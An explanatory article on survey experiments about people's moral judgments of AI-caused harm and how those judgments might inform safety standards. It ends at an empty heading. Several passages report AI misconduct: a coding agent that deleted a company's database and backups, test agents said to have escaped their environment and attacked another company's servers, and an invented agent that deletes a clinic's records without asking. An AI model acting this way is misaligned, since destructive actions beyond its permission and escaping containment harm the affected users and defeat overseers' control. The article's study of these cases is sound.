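# Survey experiments on moral judgments about AI-caused harm, and their use in safety standards

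## How a survey experiment measures moral judgment about an AI harm

In a survey experiment on moral judgment, researchers give people a short written case, randomly vary a detail of it between readers, and record how the answers change. Psychologists and philosophers developed the method on cases about human beings and now apply it to harms that involve artificial intelligence, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a program giving a judge bad advice about bail. The results interest people who have to decide how safe an AI system must be and who is responsible when it fails. Some writers think that widely shared and stable judgments should help settle these questions. Others would use the judgments only after critical filtering, and still others would exclude them.

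Researchers call a short invented case a vignette. A vignette might describe a small software company that stores a veterinary clinic's patient records. The company bought a coding agent from another firm. The agent is an AI system that writes and executes code with little supervision. The company tells it to repair a login fault, and while making the repair, the agent deletes the storage that holds the clinic's records, which have no backup. In this case, the firm that built the agent is the developer, and the software company that runs it is the deployer.

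The experiment needs two versions that differ in one fact. In the first, the developer's tests showed that the agent sometimes deletes data without asking, and the developer released it anyway. In the second, the developer never tested for this. A computer randomly assigns 400 respondents, 200 to each version, and everyone says whether the developer is to blame for the loss of the records. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and temperament, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the changed fact is the reason.

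*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports a similar real case. In late April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS later recovered the data. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

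### Six questions about one loss

A researcher could also have asked whether the developer is "responsible" for the loss. Respondents can take that word in at least six ways, and each deserves its own question:

- Causation: how far did the release of the agent cause the loss of the records?
- Wrongness: how wrong was it to release the agent in this state?
- Permissibility: was it morally allowed to release the agent in this state?
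- What should be done: should the developer have held the agent back until it asked before deleting?
- Blame: how much is the developer at fault for the loss?
- Payment: who should compensate the clinic?

The release and the lack of a backup are both causes of the loss, but identifying a cause does not necessarily imply criticism. Wrongness is a judgment about the act and comes in degrees. A permissibility question has only two answers, and a permissible act may not be the best one available. For example, a respondent may think that the developer was allowed to release the agent with a clear warning but should have waited a month. Blame is a judgment about a party, and a good excuse can remove it. If an outside laboratory had sent the developer false test results, the release would have been just as bad for the clinic, but many people would blame the laboratory instead. The law sometimes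 requires a party to pay even if it did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for damage that an employee caused.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment in which respondents read a vignette about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. They rated the human user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on causality, blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI averaged 62.2 on causality and 47.4 on blame, while the user averaged 82 on causality and 86.7 on blame. A single question about the AI's "responsibility" would not have shown whether respondents were rating its causal role or its blame.

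The ratings also depend on the scale. The two blame ratings in that experiment could add up to 134 because respondents rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one heavily without blaming the other less. A researcher can instead have respondents divide a fixed amount of fault among the parties, in which case any points given to an added party must come from the others. The mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), which also separates moral blame from financial responsibility, compares such allocations before and after removing the AI from the parties that can receive fault.

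Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight notions of responsibility, more than most studies do. They asked about bail decisions in a Florida court. Respondents rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with a separate statement for each notion, such as that the decision led to the outcome (cause), that the decision-maker should be blamed (blame) or that it should compensate those harmed (liability). They agreed most with the statement that the decision-maker should justify its decision, and least with the statements on blame and liability.

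People may not judge these things separately, however, even when asked about them separately. In the same data, the answers on cause, blame, praise and liability tended to rise and fall together. Lima and colleagues connect this with the path model of blame, in which the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues propose that people reach blame in steps. People first ask whether the party caused the breach of a norm, and if it did not, blame mostly stops there. If it did, they ask whether it acted intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the party ought to have prevented it and whether it could have. In both versions of the deletion case, the developer releases the agent and does not want the records deleted, so under this model the changed fact should affect blame through the last two questions.

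Respondents' beliefs about existing law can affect their answers about who should pay. Lima and colleagues suspect that their low liability ratings partly reflect the setting, because at least 21 US states paid nothing to wrongly convicted people. Respondents may have thought that nobody owed compensation, or that the state did. The invented clinic raises a similar problem, since some respondents will assume that its contract or insurance covers the loss. A careful vignette includes a sentence specifying whether the loss is covered.

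### The arithmetic of one comparison

Suppose that 144 of the 200 people who read the first version blame the developer, and 120 of the 200 who read the second. That is 72% and 60%, and the effect of the changed fact is the difference, 12 percentage points. Another 400 people would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures would scatter, and for two separate groups it is

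√(0.72 × 0.28 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here about 9 points, so it runs from about 3 to 21. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true difference.

The interval excludes zero, so there is decent evidence that the ignored test results raise blame, but poor evidence of how much. The data fit both an effect of 3 points, which would hardly interest a regulator, and one of 21, which might. The study could also have missed a real effect. With 200 readers per version and a true difference of 12 points, the interval excludes zero only about 70% of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target, takes about 240 readers per version. Detecting a shift from 60% to 65% with the same reliability takes nearly 1,500 per version.

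A narrow confidence interval means only that sampling error is small, and doesn't account for the choice of case. Four hundred people judged one story about one clinic, and surveying another forty thousand would not show whether their judgments hold for other cases. Lima and colleagues addressed this by drawing 100 real defendants at random from a public dataset of 7,214 and basing their vignettes on them.

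It also leaves out who answered. Random assignment makes the 12-point difference reliable, at least for the kind of people in the sample, but the 72% depends on where the sample came from. Lima and colleagues recruited paid respondents through Prolific, an online platform. In their first study, 59% of respondents were liberal, against 33% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey, and 37.5% were between 18 and 24, against about 11% of the population. To claim that "most people" blame the developer, a researcher needs a sample that resembles the population, or at least weights that correct for the mismatch.

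### Who reads which version

The deletion study as described so far has a between-subjects design, meaning each respondent sees only one version. Respondents can't tell which detail the researcher changed, so they can't adjust their answers to it. But the study doesn't show how any one person would respond to both versions, so the detail might affect few people's judgments or most people's. The 72% and 60% are equally compatible with 12% of people changing their answer between versions, all in the same direction, and with 68% changing it, 40% one way and 28% the other.

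A within-subjects design, in which each respondent judges both versions, can estimate the effect more precisely. Suppose 200 people take part, and 72% blame the developer in the first version and 60% in the second. Of these 200, 32 blame the developer only in the first version and 8 only in the second. The effect is still 12 points (24 people in 200), but the interval runs from 6 to 18 points, which is narrower than in the between-subjects design even with half as many respondents. The interval is narrower because comparing each person's two answers removes the variation in how readily different people assign blame.

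A drawback of within-subjects studies is that respondents can see what has changed between cases. Some will take the change as a hint that it ought to matter, and others will repeat their first answer to look consistent. The first case may also influence answers to the second, which is called an order effect. Researchers usually randomise the sequence so that order effects even out across the sample, but this does not remove them from any one respondent's answers. A within-subjects study seems to measure what people think once they notice the difference, while a between-subjects study seems to measure how the difference affects people who have no comparison in view. Within-subjects results may well be more relevant to a proposed rule, since people who debate a rule do compare cases. Between-subjects results are probably more relevant to predicting the public's reaction to a single accident.

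Many studies combine between-subjects and within-subjects comparisons. In Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, each respondent read one of three versions of a scenario, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself, and then rated both the user and the AI. The comparison among versions is between-subjects, and the comparison of the user with the AI is within-subjects.

A factorial design varies several details at once and includes every combination of them. Lima and colleagues varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI program, whether the advice was to grant or deny bail, and whether the defendant committed a new crime within two years. Every respondent judged one case for each of the eight combinations, in random order.

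A factorial study can show whether one detail changes the effect of another. Suppose the 400 readers in the deletion case are also told whether the software company had ordered the agent to delete nothing, so that each of the four combinations has 100 readers. If the developer's ignored tests raise blame from 60% to 78% with that order and from 60% to 66% without it, the average effect is 12 points. Its interval is the same as before, so adding the second detail doesn't make this estimate less precise. But the difference between the two effects (18 points and 6 points) is 12 points, with an interval of roughly −6 to 30, so the study cannot establish whether the order changes the effect of the tests. A lawyer would often most like to know about interactions of this kind, but most survey experiments are too small to measure them well.

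When a scenario varies 11 details instead of two, testing every combination becomes unmanageable, so researchers use a conjoint design. Respondents repeatedly choose between two profiles shown side by side, each with randomly chosen features. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) give a clear example in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most*, though they studied harm done to AI systems, not by them. Their 11 features allow 157,464 different profiles. Each of the 1,163 respondents saw 13 pairs of profiles, which showed seven of the features, and picked the one in each pair that it would be more wrong to harm.

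The analysis of those 30,238 profiles estimates an average marginal component effect for each feature, which is the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when that feature changes, averaged over the other features as they occurred in the study. Respondents were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgments "to a great extent" than one that did so "not at all", and 6.2 points more likely to choose one that was "somewhat" autonomous than one with no autonomy. Researchers could study the deletion case in the same way by showing respondents pairs of incidents that differ in testing, backups, warnings and the size of the loss, and asking in which one the developer is more at fault.

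Conjoint studies are good at ranking features, though Ladak and colleagues point out that "somewhat" may mean different things in "somewhat complex" and "somewhat intelligent". The studies are bad at showing whether people blame anyone, because a respondent who thinks the developer is blameless in both incidents must still pick one. The effects are also averages, so a minority who always choose based on one feature can outweigh a majority with a slight preference the other way.

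### Agreement and sensitivity

The deletion data show both agreement and sensitivity, which are easy to confuse. Agreement is the share of respondents who give the same judgment of the same case, which was 72% in the first version and 60% in the second. Sensitivity is how much respondents' judgments shift when a detail changes, here 12 points. Neither figure determines the other, as some further invented results show.

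| Question, and the detail that changes | Yes, first version | Yes, second version | Agreement | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the developer to blame? (It ignored its tests / it never tested) | 72% | 60% | 72% and 60% | 12 points |
| Was it permissible to delete the records? (The clinic wanted them kept / the clinic had asked for their erasure) | 4% | 95% | 96% and 95% | 91 points |
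| Should the developer pay part of the loss? (It ignored its tests / it never tested) | 51% | 50% | 51% and 50% | 1 point |

Respondents agree almost unanimously about deleting the records in each version, but their judgment reverses between versions. This does not make their judgments unstable, because the clinic's wishes are a good reason to judge differently. On payment, respondents split evenly, and the testing detail does not change the split. A report that "95% of people agree" therefore describes one case as written and does not justify conclusions about a similar case. When a report says that a judgment "did not move", the population may still be evenly divided.

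Whether high sensitivity counts against a judgment depends on what caused the shift. If two versions state the same facts and differ only in wording, such as "wiped" instead of "deleted", a 12-point shift is a framing effect and is hard to defend. If the versions differ in what the developer knew, the same shift may reflect good moral sense. A survey can measure the shift in both cases, but deciding which details should count requires a moral argument.

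Published results often make it hard to tell how much respondents agreed, because researchers report average ratings instead of the share of respondents who gave each answer. In the first experiment of Carro and Lagnado, 50 respondents judged a case in which the user had asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. They gave the user an average of 45 out of 100 for blame, with a standard deviation of 34.9. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of only about 29, so many respondents must have rated the user near one end or the other, and the average falls between these two groups. Anyone looking for shared judgments needs the distribution of ratings, or at least the share on each side of a threshold fixed in advance.

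### The standards that such judgments might inform

A safety standard is a rule stating how safe a system must be or how much care its developer must take. Technical standards are engineering requirements written by companies and standards bodies. The founder of PocketOS wanted one that would prevent an agent from completing the confirmation of a destructive command by itself, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Regulatory standards come from legislatures and public agencies, often with penalties attached. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill of October 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something. Courts set standards case by case. In negligence cases, they apply a standard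 of care, usually the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. In product liability cases, they ask whether the product was defective. A New York enforcement attorney has named product liability as a route for consumers whose money an agent mishandles, according to Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*. Courts can also impose requirements directly, and California's suit seeks an order that OpenAI change its practices, the Associated Press reported. These rules call for different survey questions. A survey meant to inform a negligence court should ask how much care people expect of a developer, while one meant to inform a rule about confirmation steps should ask what developers should build, regardless of who is to blame for a failure.

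## The view that shared and stable judgments should help set safety standards

Suppose researchers ask how much testing people expect before a developer releases a coding agent, and nearly everyone gives the same answer, both now and a month later. Some writers think this answer should count when a regulator or court decides how much testing to require. They argue from the consent of the people at risk, the need for public acceptance, and the idea that people who agree are probably right. These arguments are independent and support different uses of the survey.

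### Consent and acceptance

The veterinary clinic in the deletion case did not choose the agent that destroyed its records, and neither did the clinic's clients. According to the argument from consent, people are entitled to a say in how large a risk others may impose on them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, connect this claim with respect for human autonomy. They point out that a few decision-makers now make many of the consequential choices in AI development. They want input from everyone affected, including the general public, starting with whether to build a system for a given use at all.

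This argument doesn't depend on the public being right, just as a patient's refusal of treatment counts even if the reason for it is bad. But the argument gives less support to surveys than to votes or public consultation, because people outside the sample have had no say, and a respondent who judges a story about an invented clinic has not consented to anything. Surveys also tend to give every respondent equal weight, although the clinic's clients have more at stake than most people. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others, and they want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights.

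A more practical argument concerns public acceptance. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected judgments about unavoidable crashes of driverless cars. They write that decisions about the cars' ethical principles "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists". Even if ethicists agreed on how the cars should behave, citizens who disagreed could refuse to use them, and the benefits of the cars would be lost.

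The argument from acceptance is stronger when people can refuse the technology. Someone can decline to buy a driverless car, but the clinic's clients probably have no idea which agents have access to their records. They could only object later, through complaints, lawsuits or pressure on legislators. Policymakers could also try to change the public's mind instead of the standard. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, describe themselves as "agnostic" about whether policy should move towards people's preferences or persuade people to abandon them. They claim only that policymakers need to know what people find acceptable in either case. So the argument from acceptance gives a regulator a good reason to run the survey but a weaker reason to adopt its result.

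### Whether agreement is evidence

The argument from evidence is more ambitious, because it treats survey results as evidence of what developers ought to do. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) quotes a version of it from a position paper by Conitzer and colleagues. They suggest that combining many people's moral views might produce a morally better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

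The standard mathematical support for this idea is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and that each of n judges, where n is odd, gets it right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. If each judge is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. Judges who are only slightly better than a coin therefore make a very good jury if there are enough of them.

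The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a majority less reliable if each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time. Anyone using the theorem therefore already needs some reason to think that people tend to be right about the kind of question asked.

Survey respondents usually don't confer, but their errors may still not be independent, because something in the story they all read may mislead them all. Suppose that three-quarters of a researcher's vignettes contain nothing misleading, and each respondent judges these correctly 60% of the time. In the other quarter, a misleading detail lowers this to 40%. The average respondent is still right 55% of the time. But a majority of 101 respondents is right about 98% of the time on the first kind of vignette and 2% on the second, or 74% overall, compared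 with 84% if their errors were independent. More respondents cannot raise this above 75%, since a larger sample makes the majority more reliably wrong about the misleading quarter. The researcher also can't tell from the answers which vignettes are misleading, because both kinds tend to produce a 60–40 split.

An experiment by Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, may illustrate a shared influence on people's judgments. They asked US adults whether a repair robot may divert a runaway mine train so that it kills one miner instead of four. Of those who read the basic version, 71.1% said yes, compared with 61.8% of those told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Readers of the basic version could arguably have worked out that somebody had programmed it, so the addition gave them little new information. If the addition is a distraction, it shifts the whole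 sample in one direction, and a larger sample won't cancel the shift. If it reminds people of something important, the readers of the basic version shared an error. The theorem doesn't help to decide between these readings, and Chen and Xie say that data of this kind "cannot establish moral truths".

Stability does little to rule out a shared bias. If people give the same answer a month later, it probably didn't come from a passing mood, but a bias can last that long too. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who are unlikely to make the same mistake, for instance because they read differently worded versions of the case or grew up in different countries.

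### A system that counts votes

Noothigattu and colleagues applied this view most literally. They note that there is no agreed list of correct ethical principles to give a machine, and propose using society's combined opinions as an approximation. Their system chooses between the possible outcomes when a driverless car's brakes fail, in four steps.

The researchers first collected choices through the Moral Machine website, where 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes of a crash, or about 14 each. For each outcome, the researchers used 23 numbers to represent details such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were children, doctors or dogs.

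The second step fits a model to each voter. The model gives every feature a weight, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Voters don't always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model adds some normally distributed noise. The probability that a voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is then

Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, this is 50%, and if x scores one point more than z, it is 84%. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

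In the third step, the researchers average the weights of all the voters in advance, because a car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models. In the fourth step, the car uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and picks the one with the highest score.

The same procedure could tell a coding agent when to ask for permission. Suppose the agent can stop and ask, which costs two hours, or carry on, which puts 3,000 records at risk. Three invented voters have these weights:

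| Voter | Weight per hour of delay | Weight per 1,000 records at risk | Score for stopping | Score for carrying on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| C | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

With the average weights, carrying on scores slightly higher, so the agent carries on.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 cases by comparing its winner with the winner of a vote among rankings sampled from the individual models. The winners matched in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. This shows that averaging is a good shortcut, but the test doesn't measure how well the individual models describe the voters. In a simulation with 20 voters, models fitted to 30 choices per voter found the right winner 84.3% of the time, but the real voters made only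 about 14 choices each.

People also change their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same respondents which of two patients should get a kidney. On controversial pairs, respondents changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. A model fitted to one session will include some of this variation as if it were a real preference, which is a serious problem when the aim is to learn what a particular voter thinks. It may matter less for the average over a million voters, because random changes should mostly cancel, but the study looked at individuals and did not test combined judgments.

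Researchers call this approach virtual democracy, and they have tried it in a few other areas. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients for donations, with many participants making up to 100 comparisons. Models trained on these comparisons predicted the participants' choices with about 90% accuracy. Work on kidney exchange used the answers of 289 online workers only to break ties between plans that matched equally many patients. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the systems built so far as proofs of concept.

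Later proposals change parts of the pattern. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) examines which voting rules suit the final step. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that virtual democracy predicts preferences over a fixed set of options, and proposes a method that can also generate new ones. Bachmann and colleagues want collective input throughout development, from collecting training data to choosing what a system is trained to do. Their proposal comes closest to safety standards, because choosing a system's objectives and target accuracy can mean trading safety against cost. However, they don't specify a procedure for making these choices. The systems for cars, food and kidneys all decide individual cases. To set a standard in the same way, researchers would have to ask people to compare rules, such as requiring a month of testing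 or requiring a week.

### One set of answers, several rules

In the example with three voters, the agent carries on if it uses the average weights. If each voter's model had instead counted as one vote, stopping would have won by two to one. The results differ because averaging takes the strength of preferences into account, and C dislikes delay much more than A and B do. The voters' answers don't show which method is correct, so whoever picks the method may also be picking the standard. This is a problem for anyone who says that a standard should follow the public's judgments.

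Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out what averaging does to minorities. They imagine two groups, each with uniform preferences, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one. The larger the angle between the arrows, the more cases the groups dispute. The average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's, and the minority wins a share of disputes equal to

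(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

If a 30% minority is at 90 degrees to the majority, so the two groups agree on half of all cases, the minority wins about 26% of the disputes. At 150 degrees, where they agree on a sixth of cases, it wins about 13%. So the more the groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins falls below its share of the population.

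Averaging people's preferences assumes that they report them honestly. A majority that expects the minority to shift the average can exaggerate its own preferences to offset the shift. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the two groups reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its report alone, the majority wins every dispute.

Other methods divide the disputes differently. A simple majority vote on each case gives this minority none of them, even if everyone is honest. Picking a random person to decide each case would give it 30% on average and remove any reason to lie, but few people would want a safety rule that depends on a lottery. Chandak and colleagues propose voting rules that keep track of past decisions, so that if 30% of voters agree with each other in every round, they approve of at least about 30% of the decisions. They tested these rules by fitting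 a model to each country's Moral Machine answers and having the models vote. When the countries' preferences were not already very similar, the outcomes were much fairer than those of one model trained on everyone's answers.

Noothigattu and colleagues have a reply to part of the objection. They prove that the choice of voting rule makes little difference once they have combined the voters' models into a single model of the kind they use. If outcome a has a higher average score than outcome b, every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common in the model as the same ranking with a and b swapped. The outcome with the highest average score must therefore be a winner under any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, including plurality, in which the option with the most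 first places wins, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking.

This is a good answer to worries about choosing between plurality and Borda, but it doesn't help with the three voters, because the theorem applies only after averaging has overruled A and B. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of several models might represent the voters more accurately than a single one, and that their theorem wouldn't cover it. Several models would be most useful when a population is split into groups with different priorities.

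I think people who rely only on widely shared judgments have a better reply. If 96% of respondents say that an agent may not delete records the clinic wants kept, then majority voting, random selection and proportional rules will nearly always forbid it. Averaging will too, unless the other 4% have extremely strong preferences. The aggregation problem is therefore much worse for a system that has to decide every case than for a regulator who relies on public judgments only where people agree. But that regulator gets no help with contested questions, such as how many weeks of testing are enough.

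### What the holders do not claim

None of these writers says that survey results alone should determine a standard. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, the car uses the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not dictate an answer. They hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, with the vote deciding whatever the principles leave open. They admit that the choice of features is contentious, since many people would object to a car that considers its victims' gender or profession.

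Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* presents large online studies as an addition to opinion polls and public comment periods. Bachmann and colleagues argue that democratic governance is more than adding up preferences, and they expect that non-experts will usually need to deliberate first or have organisations represent them. Under both positions, a public body could still reject a survey's findings.

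In a 2020 paper excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology, Awad, Anderson, Anderson and Liao give the public's answers a smaller role. They strongly recommend input from experts, including ethicists and legal scholars, and suggest that policymakers may use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when the experts cannot reach a consensus. This avoids most of the trouble with Condorcet's theorem because it doesn't assume that the public knows better than the experts. But it fits poorly with the argument from acceptance, because acceptance is most at risk when the experts agree on a standard that most people reject, and in that case policymakers would not use the public's preferences.

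## The view that survey answers count only after critical filtering

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021), Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose that policymakers consult the public first and then test its answers, rather than use public preferences only to break ties among experts. They had stated the core of this idea in a short 2019 paper on driverless cars, where they wrote that public preferences should inform the cars' design only after screening for bias, and only to the degree that they match major ethical theories. The 2021 paper turns this into a procedure for making policy on any controversial new technology.

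Savulescu and colleagues reach this view by rejecting two simpler positions. If policy followed public preferences directly, it would have to follow prejudiced ones too. In smaller studies of crash-like dilemmas, many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race or disability. But a government that ignored the public would have to rely on ethical theory, and the main theories disagree about these cases. The theories also rest partly on how a small number of philosophers, whose experience of life may be peculiar, judge particular cases. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on them would therefore impose "the tyranny of the unusual few".

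### Rawls's considered judgments

The proposal adapts reflective equilibrium, a method that adjusts judgments about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. John Rawls set out an early version in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He didn't want to start from whatever opinions people happen to hold, so he began with the "considered judgments" of competent judges. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the relevant facts, keep an open mind, allow for personal bias and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were the judge's own. A considered judgment has to meet seven conditions:

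- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably one that is not especially difficult and could arise in ordinary life.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of the judgment.
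- Competent judges at other times and places have judged similar cases in the same way.
- The judge did not reach the judgment by consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls excluded judgments reached by applying principles because he wanted to use judgments to test principles. A judgment deduced from a principle would automatically agree with it, making the test circular.

An online survey about the deletion case easily meets some of these conditions, since almost no respondent has anything to gain or lose and few will consult an ethical theory. But the case is invented, and respondents read only one paragraph about it and hear from nobody involved. Rawls excluded all judgments on hypothetical cases because he wanted people to judge problems they knew and had been able to think about, and most people have had little reason to think about coding agents.

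Rawls later relaxed the conditions. According to *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022), the version in *A Theory of Justice* requires the person judging to want to get the answer right, be calm, have nothing at stake, and either feel confident or keep the same judgment over time. Judgments about invented cases can meet these conditions.

### One judgment through the procedure

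In collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a group of deliberators tests the public's judgments on its behalf, whereas Rawls's judge adjusts personal judgments to principles. For example, the group might test the judgment that a developer owes less care when the user gave the instruction that led to the harm. In the original deletion case, nobody told the agent to delete anything. Suppose instead that the software company, which is the user, told the agent to clear out old storage, and the agent deleted the clinic's records along with the rest.

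Researchers first find out whether the public holds the judgment. The survey must ask about care, specifically how much testing the developer ought to have done before release, because answers about blame can mislead. Carro and Lagnado's respondents blamed users much more for ordering the hacking than for asking only for money, but a user's guilt doesn't show that the developer may test less. The developer also has to decide how much to test before it knows what any user will say. If respondents demand the same amount of testing whichever request the user makes, the public doesn't hold the judgment and the procedure can stop.

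Recording respondents' reasons would also help. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate how acceptable various uses of AI were and to tick which of five qualities each use had, such as being risky or reducing accountability. These qualities predicted the average ratings very accurately. A similar checklist for the deletion case could include "the user could easily have prevented this" and "the developer could easily have prevented this".

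The researchers then screen the answers, discarding those that seem to come from bias or ignorance. Savulescu and colleagues want preferences that don't change with irrelevant differences in wording and order, come from people who understand the case and have had time to reflect, represent the whole population, and fit what people actually do. In the example, some respondents may well wrongly assume that an agent only does what it is told, so that the developer could not have prevented the loss. To test this, researchers could tell half the sample that a confirmation step would have cost the developer very little. If these respondents demand as much care as people who read the version without the instruction, the original judgment rested on a factual mistake and researchers should discard it. If they still demand less care, researchers should keep the judgment.

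Screening answers can miss a distortion caused by the question. The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers and disproportionately young men, but Savulescu and colleagues accepted the data as robust because demographic differences barely affected the preferences and written and pictorial versions gave the same results. Every question, however, required a choice between two outcomes. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which respondents could also ask the car to ignore features such as age and gender, and preferred that option. Its own study also suggests that people mainly prefer impartiality, and that the most popular way to achieve it is for the car to stay on course. The Moral Machine's preference for saving women over men may therefore be poor evidence of what people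 want when they have a third option. The deletion survey could have a similar flaw if respondents had to divide a fixed amount of fault, since they might lower the developer's share only to raise the user's.

The deliberators, who may include ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public, then check each remaining judgment against several ethical theories that moral philosophers take seriously. The more theories a judgment fits, the more support it has, because people with different moral outlooks can all accept the resulting policy and because the policy does not depend on one theory being correct.

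Savulescu and colleagues assess public preferences about driverless cars against three moral theories. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is whatever produces the most well-being. Under contractualism, in a simplified version of Rawls's theory, it is what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the situation. A strict Kantian view forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarians and contractualists would save the larger group, while the strict Kantian might toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. In a separate survey, only two of 109 people chose the coin when they could save either one life or five. Because the public and two of the theories agree, the preference for saving more lives has a strong claim to shape policy. None of the theories gives a reason to save women before men, so that preference is excluded however many people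 share it.

The judgment about instructions gets less support from moral theories. A utilitarian would ask whose care prevents the most harm with the least burden. The developer can add one confirmation step for all its customers and can predict that some of them will give careless instructions, so such an instruction is a poor reason for less testing. A contractualist might accept that a software company that ignored a clear warning has a weaker claim to protection. But the party seeking protection could also be the clinic, which gave no instruction and received no warning. A Kantian would probably make the same distinction, since the company can answer for a risk it knowingly chose but can't accept that risk for somebody else. Savulescu and colleagues expect theories to differ on responsibility for risk, because contractualists can appeal directly to what people deserve, while utilitarians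 consider only the consequences of treating the responsible party worse.

The obvious revision is to narrow the judgment so that a developer owes less care to a user who gave a harmful instruction despite a clear warning, but no less to anyone else. If most respondents still say that the developer owes the clinic less care after hearing about its position, the deliberators could dismiss this as a mistake. Or they could conclude that the theories leave something out, such as the unfairness of making developers pay to guard against other people's carelessness.

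Rawls's method allows either the judgments or the theories to be revised. The 2021 procedure is more limited because it aims at a defensible policy, not at settling which theory is right. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, allows deliberators to modify theories too, but concedes that it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify". The earlier paper also has no fixed rule for handling a widespread judgment that some theories support and others reject. It suggests deliberators could give more weight to the theories that better reflect public opinion. This would make the policy more popular but weaken the test, since the theories are meant to catch the public's mistakes.

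Finally, the deliberators draft a policy from the judgments that survive the filtering. They might require confirmation before any irreversible deletion, regardless of who gave the instruction, and relax the developer's duty only for losses to a user who confirmed after a specific warning. The proposal would then go through the normal democratic process, which could still reject it.

### Letting respondents do the filtering

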